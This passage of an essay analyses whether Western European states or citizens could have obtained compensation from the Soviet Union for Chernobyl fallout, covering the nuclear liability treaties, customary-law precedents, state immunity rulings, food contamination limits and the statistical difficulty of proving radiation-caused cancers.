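The two treaties work in much the same way, as Šoljan (1998) explains in *Modernization of the International Regime of Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*. The operator of a nuclear plant is strictly liable for the damage from an accident. Nobody else is liable, so victims need not find out whether a designer or supplier was to blame. The operator must also carry insurance or other financial security. In exchange, the treaties allow a cap on the operator's liability, give victims ten years to sue, and require them to sue in the courts of the country where the accident happened.

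The Paris Convention was for OECD members, and the Soviet Union was not one. The Vienna Convention was open to all states, but few with nuclear plants joined it. The Soviet Union did not join, and Russia was still not a party in 1998.

Even if the Soviet Union had joined the Vienna Convention before 1986, most West European victims would have had no rights under it, because their governments belonged to the Paris Convention and the two treaties had no legal link. Each treaty applied only when the accident and the damage both occurred in its member states, so neither covered fallout that drifted from a Vienna country to a Paris country. States agreed to close this gap only in 1988.

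Austria had joined neither treaty. Its environment ministry, BMLUK, explains in *Nuclear liability* that Austria objects to the caps, to making the operator alone liable and to the rule about courts. Even with the gap closed, that rule would have required a Bavarian dairy farmer to sue in a Soviet court. The Vienna Convention guaranteed compensation only for death, injury and lost or damaged property. It left other losses to the law of the court hearing the case, so Soviet law would have decided whether she could recover anything for milk she had poured away on official advice.

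She would also have had to share a small fund. The convention let a state cap its operators' liability at as little as five million dollars per accident. It defined the dollar by its 1963 gold value of 35 dollars an ounce, so the minimum equalled about 143,000 ounces of gold, or about 50 million dollars at the 1986 price of roughly 350 dollars an ounce. West Germany's compensation schemes alone came to more than 200 million dollars at the exchange rates of the time. If the Soviet Union had chosen the minimum, the whole fund would have covered less than a quarter of that sum, with nothing left for anyone else, including the victims in Ukraine and Belarus.

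### Three sources for a claim between states

A government could still rely on customary international law, the rules that bind all states because states generally follow them and regard them as law. The best precedent was Trail Smelter, the 1941 decision that held Canada responsible for fumes crossing into the United States.

The smelter processed lead and zinc, and its two tall chimneys emitted sulphur dioxide fumes. The tribunal found no international ruling on air or water pollution, so it turned to cases in which the US Supreme Court had settled pollution disputes between American states. It concluded that international law contained the same rule against serious and clearly proven injury. It awarded money and ordered the smelter to stop causing damage. Canada was liable for more than 350,000 dollars in all, according to Van Dyke (2006) in *Liability and Compensation for Harm Caused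 by Nuclear Activities*.

Canada was responsible even though it had not run the smelter or meant any harm. Van Dyke quotes another lawyer, M. B. Akehurst, who explains that international law permits a state to have a smelter but does not permit the smelter's fumes to injure the neighbours. By the same reasoning, the Soviet Union was entitled to run a reactor at Chernobyl but not to contaminate Sweden with caesium.

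A Soviet lawyer could have answered that the two cases were different. The smelter had polluted Washington for years in the ordinary course of business, and Canada could see that it would continue, whereas Chernobyl was a single accident. The tribunal's rule covers how a state uses its territory or permits others to use it, and it is unclear whether a state "permits" an accidental explosion.

The Corfu Channel case, which arose after British warships struck mines off Albania, was more useful on the duty to warn. The International Court of Justice held that Albania, knowing of the minefield, should have notified shipping in general and warned the approaching warships. Malone notes that the only treaty on the subject, from 1907, applied in wartime. The court therefore relied on broader principles: considerations of humanity, freedom of navigation and every state's duty not to knowingly let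 its territory be used against the rights of others.

This reasoning would have helped a claimant in 1986, when there was no binding treaty on reporting nuclear accidents. If Albania could owe a warning without a treaty, so could the Soviet Union. But the word "knowingly" limits the precedent. Soviet officials knew within hours that the reactor had exploded, so the precedent fits their silence much better than it fits the explosion, unless the claimant could show that officials had known the reactor was dangerous.

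The third source was the declaration that states adopted at a United Nations conference in Stockholm in 1972. Under its Principle 21, states have a right to exploit their own resources and a responsibility to "ensure" that activities under their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states. This wording suits a claimant because it covers any activity and any kind of pollution, but a declaration does not bind states as a treaty does. The next principle further weakens a claimant's case. It calls on states to cooperate in developing the law on liability for such damage, which suggests that the law was incomplete. In 1986 the International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts rules for states to consider, was still studying when states should pay for harm from lawful activities.

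Australia and New Zealand had already sued France at the International Court of Justice in the early 1970s over fallout from its nuclear tests in Polynesia. Van Dyke describes their argument as one of trespass, since the particles had entered their airspace without permission. The same argument would have been attractive after Chernobyl, because a government can prove trespass without proving damage. But the court ended the case in 1974 without deciding the point, after France said it would stop testing in the atmosphere. It also counted against the argument that the Trail Smelter tribunal had refused to award compensation for fumes merely crossing a border.

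### Strict liability or a failure of care

Principle 21 offers some support for strict liability between states, since a state that promises to ensure a result has arguably failed if the result does not occur. Supporters could also point to the nuclear treaties, which make operators pay even when they are not at fault, and to a 1972 treaty that makes states pay for damage their space objects cause when they fall to the ground.

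These treaties also support the opposite conclusion. States had written strict liability into agreements for particular risks, which suggests that they did not think it applied already. In the nuclear treaties, they had also capped it. A tribunal would have taken a large step by finding that states had silently accepted the same liability towards each other without a cap.

Even West Germany, which had more to gain from strict liability than most states, was cautious. In November 1987 its delegate told the legal committee of the UN General Assembly that states accepted liability in principle, but that precise rules were proving difficult to derive from existing custom. The delegate regarded strict liability as a fallback for cases in which nobody had broken a rule, and suggested that where a state had broken a specific safety rule, the law might presume it had been careless. Victims would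 then not have had to prove negligence, but this was a proposal for future law.

The safer argument was that the Soviet Union had failed to exercise due diligence. Van Dyke defines due diligence as having laws and controls capable of protecting other states effectively, or more loosely as "the conduct to be expected of a good government". The standard varies with a government's capabilities. Van Dyke considers it highest where the government itself starts or regulates the dangerous activity.

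A claimant must normally show that the conduct it complains of was the state's own, which lawyers call attribution. The Soviet state had approved Chernobyl's design, owned the plant, employed the crew and written the safety rules, so it would have been hard to blame a private party. If a private company had run the plant, Moscow might have blamed the company and defended its own inspectors.

A claimant could then have alleged three separate breaches, and they were not equally strong.

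Part of Malone's argument concerns the reactor's design. Malone describes a reactor with no containment, a rudimentary emergency backup system and a graphite core of a kind that other countries had largely abandoned. A fire in a British graphite reactor at Windscale in 1957 had already shown one of the dangers. On this argument, a good government would have rebuilt such reactors or closed them.

A claim over the reactor's design needed a rule that the design had broken. Before 1986 there was little binding international law on the safety of nuclear plants, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, although aircraft and ships had long had binding rules. Governments had treated nuclear plant safety as a domestic matter because a plant stays in one place. The claimant would have had to argue from the practice of other careful states, and Malone overstates how uniform that was. Britain, for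 example, still generated electricity in graphite reactors, although they were cooled by gas and differed greatly from Chernobyl's. The best evidence on the design was the private account to the Politburo, which foreign governments could not see.

The conduct of the test was a much better ground for a claim. The crew had run the reactor with its emergency cooling off, which Soviet safety rules forbade. By Malone's account, the technicians also withdrew all but a few of the control rods, which slow the nuclear reaction, and disconnected the system that moved the rods automatically. The shift manager tried to stop the reaction within forty seconds of the test starting, but it was already too late.

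A claimant would not have needed an international safety standard, because the crew had broken the Soviet Union's own safety rules, as Soviet experts largely acknowledged in Vienna that August. Moscow might have replied that its rules were sound and a few individuals had disobeyed them. That is a respectable defence for a state that only supervises a private plant, but a poor one for a state whose own employees carried out the experiment. A claimant could also have asked why nobody at the plant had been able to stop them.

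The late warning would have been the third complaint. In May 1986 Edith Brown Weiss, a professor at Georgetown University, told the Los Angeles Times that states owe each other "timely and adequate notice" of such accidents, with enough information to assess the risk and take protective steps. Weiss derived this duty from the Corfu Channel case. US Secretary of State George Shultz also thought international law required prompt notice, according to Peterson (1994) in *State Responsibility in Environmental Law*.

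Moscow had a fair answer on the law. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States had proposed a convention on nuclear safety cooperation and emergency assistance. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency reports that other governments saw the benefit of a binding agreement but expected it to take a long time, so the International Atomic Energy Agency produced advisory guidelines first. Its guidelines on reporting accidents date from 1985. A Soviet lawyer could argue that only a year before Chernobyl, states had considered notification and chosen to recommend it rather than require it.

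Even if a claimant had won this argument by citing Corfu Channel, it might have recovered little for the delay. West Germany's Radiation Protection Commission first advised dairy farmers on 2 May, four days after the Soviet announcement, so few of their losses can have come from the initial silence. Sweden had a better complaint, because the radioactive cloud reached it before the Soviet Union announced the accident.

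### The view that there was no rule to break

Some lawyers thought the case for compensation had no legal basis. "Apart from specific treaties, countries have not been held responsible for trans-border pollution," Phillip Trimble, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the Los Angeles Times. Many of his colleagues wanted countries to bear such responsibility, but he thought the law had not established it.

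Trail Smelter is a weaker answer to this than it seems, because Canada had signed a treaty to have the dispute settled. John Lawrence Hargrove, who directed the American Society of International Law, called it the classic case and said there were not many others. Customary law depends on what states do, and hardly any had paid for pollution abroad without a treaty that required it. When the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency took up the question after the accident, it noted that the existing conventions dealt only with operators. Šoljan reports that the board saw a need to establish principles for claims against states, which suggests that governments considered the existing rules inadequate.

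Malone, by contrast, was certain that the Soviet Union was responsible. They disagreed partly because they had different duties in mind. Trimble's objection is strong against strict liability, which had very little support in state practice. It is weaker against a duty to take reasonable care, which Corfu Channel supports without any treaty on pollution. A tribunal that heard the evidence about the test would probably have found a breach of that duty, but a claimant's lawyers could not have promised their minister that result.

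The governments were also partly responsible for the scarcity of precedents. A formal, reasoned claim by Sweden or Britain would itself have been state practice, and a Soviet payment would have been stronger evidence of it. Because no government made a claim, the next claimant would have to rely on the same two old cases.

### No court with power over Moscow

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have agreed to let it. A state can agree in advance for future disputes, which is called accepting the court's compulsory jurisdiction, or it can agree to a single case. The Soviet Union had never accepted compulsory jurisdiction. The United States no longer accepted it either, having withdrawn its acceptance in October 1985 after the court took up a complaint by Nicaragua.

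The alternative was a special tribunal like the one for Trail Smelter. Canada, which shared a long border and traded heavily with the United States, had agreed to that tribunal by treaty. But the Soviet government called Kohl's demand insolent, so it was unlikely to help set up a tribunal to consider it.

This explains why no international court ever ruled on Chernobyl, but only partly explains why no government presented a claim, because a foreign ministry can deliver one without going to court. Moscow could have ignored such a claim at little legal risk, so the claimant would have needed another way to apply pressure.

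### Private suits and state immunity

Private plaintiffs could sue in national courts, but there the Soviet Union could plead state immunity, which protects a state from being tried in another state's courts. Until 1945 German courts applied this rule without exception, even to private disputes, according to a German Constitutional Court judgment published in English by the University of Texas School of Law. The Constitutional Court found that international law no longer required immunity in every case. The modern rule protects acts of government, such as refusing a visa, but not commercial ones, such as leaving a plumber's bill unpaid.

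When several people sued over Chernobyl, German and Austrian judges had to consider whether running a nuclear power station is a commercial act, like hiring a plumber, or a sovereign act, like refusing a visa.

Even delivering the court papers was difficult. *Garden Contamination Case (1)* (1989), a law report of German decisions from February and March 1987, covers whether the foreign ministry could send a writ to the Soviet Union and whether a plaintiff could sue the Soviet ambassador instead.

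That September, a court in Bonn ruled that immunity did not protect the Soviet Union from claims for harm caused by its energy production, because this was a non-sovereign activity. The ruling helped the plaintiff very little, however. Kokott (1988) summarises it in *Deutsche Rechtsprechung in völkerrechtlichen Fragen 1987*, a survey of German decisions on international law.

The court thought that the failure to warn and inform might have been an international wrong. But any such wrong would have been to West Germany as a state, and only West Germany could demand reparation for it. For ordinary civil liability, the court held that the proper defendant was the Chernobyl power station, which was a separate legal person under Soviet law. The station was liable for damage with its own assets, which now included a destroyed reactor in an evacuated zone.

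German law sometimes lets a plaintiff hold a company's owner liable, for instance because the owner controls the company too closely or has given it too little capital. The court considered this, but the plaintiff had not presented enough facts for either argument. The issues in the case also appear in *Garden Contamination Case (2)* (1989), where the editors' list includes the question of who operated the plant, immunity and the duty to inform.

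Under the ruling, a resident of West Germany could sue in a German court but had no right to rely on the Soviet Union's breach of international law. The West German government did have that right, but there was no international court where it could bring the case. The claims it had taken over from its farmers did not solve this, because they were still civil claims and would have met the same objection about the proper defendant.

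The power station's separate legal status would have mattered less in a claim between governments. The Trail Smelter tribunal had already held a state responsible for the conduct of a private company, and a government could also have complained that the Soviet authorities themselves had failed to supervise the plant and give warning.

Austrian judges disposed of a similar suit without ruling on immunity. Two Viennese lawyers owned one hunting ground and leased another. After Chernobyl, the authorities banned shooting there because of the radioactivity. The lawyers claimed 31,000 schillings for preventing extra damage by the surviving game and 7,380 for roe deer they could not shoot, together roughly 3,000 dollars. They also asked for a ruling that the Soviet Union was liable for their future losses.

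The lower courts found that the Soviet Union had no property in Vienna that an Austrian court could seize, because its embassy and cultural institute did not count. The lawyers then asked the Supreme Court (Oberster Gerichtshof) to name a court that could hear the case, arguing that suing in the Soviet Union was impossible or unreasonable. The judges refused in January 1988, in *TE OGH 1988/1/13 3Nd511/87* (1988). No treaty provided for enforcing an Austrian judgment of this kind in the Soviet Union, and there was nothing to seize in Austria, so a long and expensive trial would almost certainly have produced a judgment that could not be enforced.

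The lawyers had argued that Soviet judges would all be biased. The Supreme Court called this a mere insinuation and thought that even a laborious attempt in a Soviet court made more sense than a worthless trial in Vienna. It was generous to the Soviet courts but right about enforcement. It left the lawyers free to try again if they found private Soviet property in Austria.

Another Austrian plaintiff sued over injury to health. The *Radiation Contamination Claim Case* (1991) lists largely the same issues, including whether a court could seize embassy buildings and whether a suit in the Soviet Union would lead to a denial of justice.

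Only six weeks after turning the two lawyers away, the Austrian Supreme Court settled the immunity question in a case unrelated to Chernobyl. An Austrian landowner wanted to stop a neighbouring state from building a nuclear plant. The court held that building and running such a plant was commercial activity, so immunity did not apply, according to CAHDI's *X. Y. (individual) v. X (State)* (1988), an entry in a European database of immunity cases. It also accepted that the landowner could not reasonably sue in the neighbouring state, where the law treated the matter as public law and allowed no civil claim.

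State immunity was thus less of a barrier to Chernobyl suits than one might expect, at least in these two countries. But it still protected the embassy and other official property, which made up most of the Soviet Union's known assets there, so a plaintiff could have won the case and found nothing to collect.

### Whether the claim would be stronger today

A government with a similar complaint today could cite more law, though that law would not apply to an accident in 1986. The International Law Commission finished its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Under these, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct can be an omission, and the state need not have intended any harm. A claimant could therefore rely on either the test itself or a failure to supervise it.

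The articles do not list states' obligations, so they leave the dispute between strict liability and due diligence unresolved. The International Court of Justice has done more to define those obligations. In 1996 it declared that states have a general obligation to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states, and that this obligation is part of international law. Trimble's objection would be much harder to make after that. By 2006 Van Dyke thought that a duty to compensate for injuries from nuclear activities was "certainly part of customary international law", although measuring the damage and putting the duty into practice remained difficult. His view of customary law is a little optimistic, given how few states had ever paid compensation.

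The court returned to the subject on 23 July 2025 in an advisory opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (United Nations, 2025). The judges agreed unanimously that states must prevent significant harm to the environment, according to a summary of the same name by the environmental law group ELAW (2025). The opinion is about greenhouse gases, but the duty comes from customary law and is not limited to them.

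Three points in it would help a state in Sweden's position. UNRIC's *Climate* explains that the duty binds all states, whichever treaties they have joined. A government therefore could not escape it by staying out of conventions as the Soviet Union did. A state that breaches the duty can be legally responsible, according to IISD's *Historic International Court of Justice Opinion Confirms States’ Climate Obligations*. *A landmark climate verdict*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, stresses that states owe the duty to the international community as a whole. Governments with no losses of their own could therefore support the complaint, although they could not seek compensation for themselves.

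A nuclear claimant would have one advantage over a climate claimant, because the fallout of 1986 came from a single reactor whose owner was known within days, while greenhouse gases come from every country.

The opinion offers less support for strict liability. UNRIC describes the measures that states must take as "appropriate", among other things, which implies a standard of reasonable care. A government whose reactor exploded despite good rules, honest inspectors and a competent crew could still argue that it had done what the law required, though the Soviet Union would have found that argument difficult to make.

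The court can give an advisory opinion without the agreement of any particular state, because it is answering a question from a UN body. In this case the General Assembly had asked in March 2023. After another Chernobyl, affected governments could try to have the Assembly ask about that accident too. They would get the court's view of the law, but an order to pay would still require the consent of the state that had caused the damage.

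## Proving and pricing the damage

Even if the Soviet Union had agreed to a tribunal, a claimant would have had to prove its losses, show that the fallout had caused them, and establish how much compensation was due. The Trail Smelter arbitrators had asked for clear and convincing evidence of injury. A government could have come close to meeting that standard for milk and meat that officials kept off the market. It would have struggled to meet it for lost sales of uncontaminated goods, and even more for cancers that might appear decades later.

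### Food that officials kept off the market

West Germany's Radiation Protection Commission advised dairies to sell fresh milk only if it had no more than 500 becquerels of iodine-131 per litre. Werner Eich told the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's workshop that dairies were to turn the rest into products that could be stored. Storage helps because iodine-131 decays quickly, with 2,000 becquerels falling to about 60 in forty days.

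Other authorities chose very different intervention levels. Most of the figures below come from Gray, the European Commission official. The last row comes from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and gives the values for trade agreed by the Codex Alimentarius, an international food standards body.

| Authority | Iodine-131 in milk (becquerels per kilogram or litre) | Caesium in meat (becquerels per kilogram) |
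|---|---|---|
| European Community | 500 | 600 |
| Finland | 2,000 | 1,000 (caesium-137 only) |
| Sweden | 2,000 | 300 (caesium-137 only) |
| United States | 296 (56 in infant food) | 2,800, later 370 |
| Canada | 10 | 600 |
| Philippines | not given | 6 |
| European Community's radiation experts, from November 1986 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Codex Alimentarius, 1989 | 100 | 1,000 |

Milk with 1,000 becquerels of iodine per litre was unfit for sale in Munich but acceptable in Helsinki. A lawyer for Moscow could have argued that the German rule, rather than the fallout, caused the loss in Munich, since the same contamination caused none in Helsinki.

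Some limits also changed after the fallout had landed. In November 1986 the US Department of Agriculture cut its limit for caesium in meat from 2,800 to 370 becquerels per kilogram. That same month, Norway raised its limit for reindeer meat to 6,000. Reindeer meat with 2,000 becquerels per kilogram therefore became acceptable in Norway just as meat with that level became unacceptable in the United States. The Philippine limit of 6 was far below the natural radioactivity of the human body, which contains about 80 becquerels of radioactive potassium per kilogram.

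The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency accepts part of this criticism. It thinks that some decisions looked like overreactions even at the time, and that governments often destroyed or turned away slightly contaminated food to avoid trivial radiation doses.

The law usually requires someone who creates a danger to pay for reasonable steps to avoid it. If a tanker spills acid outside a restaurant and the owner clears the building and throws away forty dinners, the tanker company should pay for the dinners even if no acid got inside. The test is whether a careful person would have done the same with the information available at the time, even if the danger later turns out to have been small.

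Later versions of the nuclear liability treaties contain a similar test, requiring measures to be "appropriate and proportionate" (Suttenberg, *Who Pays?*, 2016). A court must consider the extent of the damage, the scientific expertise and how likely the measures were to work when the authorities took them. Every country that answered the question for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's 2001 workshop could compensate people for preventive measures after a nuclear accident. These rules are for civil suits and most date from after 1986, but a tribunal hearing a claim between states would probably have used a similar test.

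The German advice on milk passes that test fairly easily. Iodine was getting into milk, which small children drink a lot of, and nobody outside the Soviet Union knew how much more was coming. Gray writes that the total absence of Soviet information weighed heavily in governments' decisions about imports. Because Moscow had not described the release to its neighbours, it was in a weak position to complain that they had overestimated it.

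Other limits also support the figure of 500. The European Community's radiation experts later arrived at the same number by calculating a limit for iodine in milk from the dose it would give, and the Codex value for milk is stricter. In *Radiation Exposure to the Population of Europe Following the Chernobyl Accident*, Drozdovitch, Bouville and colleagues (2007) conclude that the precautions of keeping cows off fresh grass and avoiding fresh milk and leafy vegetables substantially reduced children's thyroid doses.

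West Germany would have had more trouble defending its limit for leafy vegetables. Several other Community governments complained in May 1986 that it was too strict, and Moscow could have cited their complaints. The Commission had recommended 350 becquerels of iodine per kilogram for these vegetables, based on the most restrictive national limits, whereas the experts' later figure for foods other than milk was 3,000. A tribunal might still have accepted the destruction of spinach in the first anxious week of May.

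The Community's caesium limits are harder to justify as protection against radiation. Scientists had recommended a limit of 1,000 becquerels per kilogram, but the Council of member governments set lower limits, partly because some trading partners had done so.

The experts' later figure of 5,000 is far higher, in large part because of one assumption about diet. They began with a dose of 5 millisieverts in a year. (The sievert measures radiation dose to the body, and a European receives about one millisievert a year from natural sources, excluding radon gas.) They then assumed that only a tenth of people's diet would be contaminated up to the limit, whereas American officials had assumed that all of it would be. If the experts had done the same, their figure would have been 500, slightly below the limit the Council chose.

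A claimant could therefore have defended 600 as a very cautious figure, but it would have been harder to justify claiming compensation from Moscow for a limit chosen to satisfy foreign customers.

Britain was in a better position because its limit for sheep was 1,000, the figure that the scientists had recommended and the Codex later adopted. Moscow's best argument would have been that the restriction, though sensible in 1986, was much less so by 2012, when the Food Standards Agency found the risk to consumers very low. A tribunal might have stopped the compensation at some date in between.

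Sweden's limit of 300 made sense for herders who ate reindeer every day, but less sense for a family in Stockholm who ate it at Christmas. However, many reindeer from the worst-affected districts measured above 10,000, exceeding even Norway's relaxed limit. A tribunal could have accepted the overreaction argument and reduced the claim, refusing to pay for a carcass that measured 500 but still paying for those above 10,000.

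### Putting a price on the food

A claimant must also take reasonable steps to limit its loss. German dairies had made powder from contaminated milk. Eich recalled that a developing country had wanted to buy it, but the sale was not allowed for political or ethical reasons. Destroying the powder cost 50 million marks. Moscow could have argued that West Germany should have accepted the buyer, though few judges would have blamed a government for refusing to export food that it would not let its own people eat.

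In Greece, about 60,000 tons of durum wheat from the 1986 harvest exceeded the limit of 600 becquerels per kilogram. Most of the caesium was on the outside of the grain, so the semolina milled from it was well below the limit. But Greek growers sold much of their wheat unmilled to Italian pasta makers, and Italian law applied the limit to the whole grain. Sellers eventually mixed the wheat with about twice as much clean grain and reportedly accepted 50 dollars a ton less than the normal price.

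Gray puts the net loss at 100 million dollars, but his own figures do not support this. Sixty thousand tons mixed with twice as much clean wheat makes 180,000 tons, and a discount of 50 dollars a ton on that comes to 9 million. The Soviet side could easily have rebutted a Greek claim for 100 million.

### Lost sales and empty hotels

Pure economic loss is money a person loses without suffering any injury or damage to property. Many legal systems refuse to compensate it, or do so only in special cases, mainly because it is hard to decide where liability should end. If shoppers stop buying radishes, the grower loses income, but so do the driver who would have carried the radishes to market and the café where the driver would have had lunch.

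Most countries that sent replies to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency for its workshop covered injury and property damage. Only a few expressly covered pure economic loss, and Sweden did so only in certain circumstances. Almost none covered damage to reputation. Japan, however, covered any kind of damage with a reasonable causal link to radiation exposure.

British nuclear law was particularly narrow, compensating only injury and property damage caused by the radioactive properties of nuclear material. If Britain had claimed on behalf of the tourist businesses that Paul Flynn raised in Parliament, it would have asked Moscow to pay for a kind of loss that British law did not clearly require British nuclear operators to cover.

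The later Vienna Convention is somewhat wider. According to Suttenberg, it can cover income people lose because a place they depend on has suffered significant environmental damage. The owner of a fishing lodge on a lake with contaminated trout might recover under that rule. A Stockholm hotel keeper who lost guests only because of alarming news reports would have to rely on another clause, which leaves other economic losses to the law of the court hearing the case.

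Even a sympathetic tribunal would have needed to know how much business the accident had cost. Using monthly figures, Gray found that the Community's exports of milk and concentrated milk were already 22 per cent below normal in the four months before the accident. They were 17 per cent below normal in the next four months and had recovered by the end of the year. Exports for the whole of 1986 were 13 per cent below their average for the two previous years and the following one, but a claim based on that annual total would have charged the Soviet Union for a slump that began before the accident.

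Some sales were only delayed. Thailand introduced severe controls in November 1986, and the following month its imports from the Community fell to less than a fifth of the usual level. Within three months, imports had more than made up the shortfall.

Companies also set their own limits. Some breweries refused malt with more than 10 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, although brewing dilutes the caesium considerably. A maltster who lost such a customer had in some sense lost money because of Chernobyl, but the brewery had made a commercial decision that no government required.

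This affects how much of West Germany's spending Moscow might have had to repay. The payments under Section 38 were mainly for stored feed and destroyed crops. The ex gratia payments, more than half of the total, went mostly to growers and businesses that had suffered from the general slump. These recipients were often just as badly hurt, but their losses were much closer to pure economic loss, and Bonn would have found it hard to recover any of that money.

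### Cancers that no patient could prove

*The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe* (Cardis, Krewski and colleagues, 2006) estimated how many cancers the accident would cause in 40 European countries by 2065. It calculated the average dose in each country and applied cancer-risk models from studies of other irradiated populations. The models predict about 16,000 thyroid cancers and 25,000 other cancers, and about 16,000 deaths from the two together. At least half of the cases would be in Belarus, Ukraine and the worst-affected parts of Russia, and up to about 18,000 would be elsewhere.

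The ranges are wide, for example 3,400 to 72,000 thyroid cancers and 6,700 to 38,000 deaths. The models also assume that risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level. Scientists disagree about whether this is true at doses as low as most Europeans received.

Suppose that a Swedish cancer patient sued, or that the Swedish government claimed on the patient's behalf. In many countries a civil claimant must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, which means a probability above 50 per cent. A tumour caused by Chernobyl looks like any other, so the best available evidence is usually statistical:

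*probability that the accident caused a case = extra cases caused by the accident ÷ all cases in the exposed group*

If a group would normally have 100 cancers and radiation adds 10, the probability that radiation caused any one patient's cancer is 10 out of 110, or about 9 per cent. It passes 50 per cent only if radiation more than doubles the usual number of cancers.

Across Europe, the accident would account for 41,000 of several hundred million cancer cases. Cardis and colleagues put its share of cancer deaths at about 0.01 per cent. To show that the accident had more likely than not caused a death, a claimant would need a share above 50 per cent, about 5,000 times as high.

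The next table shows this alongside the average doses that Drozdovitch and colleagues calculated for 1986 to 2005. The shares for individual countries are rough estimates, scaled from the European figure in proportion to dose.

| Population | Average dose (millisieverts) | Share of cancer deaths due to the accident |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.05 | 0.001% |
| Germany | 0.17 | 0.003% |
| Sweden | 0.31 | 0.006% |
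| Europe | 0.5 | 0.01% |
| Austria | 0.98 | 0.02% |
| Finland | 1.36 | 0.03% |
| Clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the most strictly controlled zones | 66 | 3.5% |

Someone who lived on wild game in a contaminated valley would have received a higher dose than the national average. But even the average clean-up worker or evacuee, whose dose was more than two hundred times the Swedish average, would fall far short of 50 per cent.

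Thyroid cancer in Ukraine shows that a population's loss can be almost certain even when no individual can prove their own. *Cancers after Chornobyl* describes a group of 360,700 people who lived in contaminated parts of the Zhytomyr and Kyiv regions in 1986. Researchers expected 347.5 thyroid cancers in this group between 1990 and 2016 and counted 450. An excess that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

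About 100 of the 450 patients would therefore not have had the disease without the extra risk, but nobody can tell which 100. Each patient has, on average, a 23 per cent chance of being one of them, so under a more-likely-than-not rule all 450 would lose. A patient who received a high dose as a small child would have a stronger case than the average patient. One-year-olds in the Gomel region of Belarus received about 340 times the average thyroid dose of one-year-olds in Germany, but they were Soviet citizens, so no foreign government could have claimed for them.

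A government could try to avoid the problem by claiming for its whole population at once. Sweden had about 8.4 million people in 1986. If deaths are proportional to population and dose, the European estimate implies about 150 extra cancer deaths there by 2065 (range about 60 to 350). The government would only have to say that there would probably be about that many deaths, without identifying the victims.

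It could never confirm the number, though, because the extra deaths come to about two a year in a country where cancer kills roughly 20,000. Chance alone typically moves an annual count of that size by about 140, the square root of 20,000.

Large studies have found no evidence to support such a claim. *Cancer Incidence of Finnish Sami* describes a study of 2.1 million people in Finland that compared cancer rates before and after the accident in areas with different levels of fallout. The rates did not differ systematically with exposure. Parkin, Clayton and colleagues (1996), in *Childhood leukaemia in Europe after Chernobyl*, found a slight rise in childhood leukaemia up to 1991, but the rise was unrelated to where the fallout had landed. These results are consistent with both the small effects that the models predict and no effect at all.

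A claimant in 1986 would have had even less evidence, because these studies and dose estimates came later. Any sum claimed for future cancers would have been a forecast based on provisional measurements.

### What the International Court of Justice has accepted since

Two later judgments suggest how a tribunal might have dealt with incomplete evidence. One is the International Court of Justice's 2018 ruling in *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area*. Nicaragua had sent soldiers into a Costa Rican wetland, cut down trees and dug channels there. The court had already held Nicaragua responsible, so it only had to decide how much Nicaragua owed.

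Costa Rica asked for $6.7 million, and Nicaragua thought it owed no more than $188,504. Each side used its own method to value the damaged wetland, and the court adopted neither. It required a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury, and rejected two of Costa Rica's six categories of environmental loss because Costa Rica had not shown any damage. For the other four, which included the trees and the wildlife, it made one overall assessment and awarded $120,000. *Declaration of Judge Gevorgian* restates the underlying principle that a lack of adequate evidence about the extent of damage does not necessarily rule out compensation.

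The court was much stricter about expenses. It refused compensation for food, water and some fuel because there was too little evidence, and for two satellite images because the invoices did not show which area they covered. It also refused compensation for the regular salaries of officials, whom Costa Rica would have had to pay anyway. The total award was 378,890.59 dollars with interest, according to ESCR-Net, a network of human rights groups. This was less than 6 per cent of what Costa Rica had asked for.

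A case note also titled *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* points out that this was the court's first award for environmental damage and only its third award of compensation of any kind. By 1986 the court had awarded compensation only once, in the Corfu Channel case.

The second judgment, Congo v. Uganda, concerned far greater harm and even poorer records. In February 2022 the court ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo 325 million dollars for its part in a war between 1998 and 2003. Congo had asked for more than 11 billion. It blamed Uganda for 180,000 civilian deaths, but the court thought the evidence pointed to between 10,000 and 15,000. The court awarded a single sum of 225 million dollars for all the harm to people, within the range the evidence suggested, without insisting on documents for each victim. It rejected Congo's claim for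 damage to its economy as a whole because Congo had not shown a direct enough link to Uganda's conduct.

The award for thousands of unnamed dead might help a government claiming for future cancers, although the court knew that people had died in the Congo and was unsure only how many. Sweden's 150 deaths are a prediction that no later count can check. The court's treatment of the Congolese economy suggests that claiming for a general fall in tourism or trade would also be difficult.

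### What a claimant could have recovered

The farm losses fit the court's approach much better. If a tribunal had found the Soviet Union responsible, West Germany could probably have recovered most of the 209 million marks it paid under Section 38. It could have shown that there was contamination and that the official advice was reasonable at the time, and it could have produced the farmers' claim forms.

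Bonn's payments would not have settled the amount, because the flat rates were only quick estimates of the farmer's actual loss in extra feed or ruined spinach. Moscow could have demanded proof that the rate for milk was close to the real cost of feed. The agriculture ministry should have been able to supply that proof from ordinary farm accounts. Bonn would have had a weak claim for the cost of the 15 officials whom the Federal Office of Administration moved from other sections, because they were already on the payroll.

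Britain's case was smaller but in one respect clearer, because its payments made up the shortfall in price on marked sheep and so followed the actual loss quite closely. Inspectors had also tested each animal. A tribunal might have reduced compensation for the later years' payments, but would have had little reason to refuse it for those of 1986 and 1987. Even Oregon might have recovered part of its $73,000 if the federal government had pursued the bill and the state had spent the money on laboratory fees rather than regular salaries.

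A state could claim for some losses without proving all of them. West Germany could have left out the losses involving hotels, radishes and cancers and still claimed about 100 million dollars from Moscow at the exchange rates of the time. It had most of the paperwork in Cologne by the end of 1986, so a lack of proof cannot explain why it made no claim.

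## Why governments chose not to press a claim

West Germany could have presented a claim and decided not to. Governments may have stayed silent because they feared setting a precedent, expected no money, wanted good relations with Gorbachev, or preferred new rules to compensation. The evidence for these explanations is uneven. A minister's own account is the strongest evidence, although ministers tend to give the reason that sounds best in public. Government papers from the time come next, and later inferences are much weaker.

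### Acid rain and reactors at home

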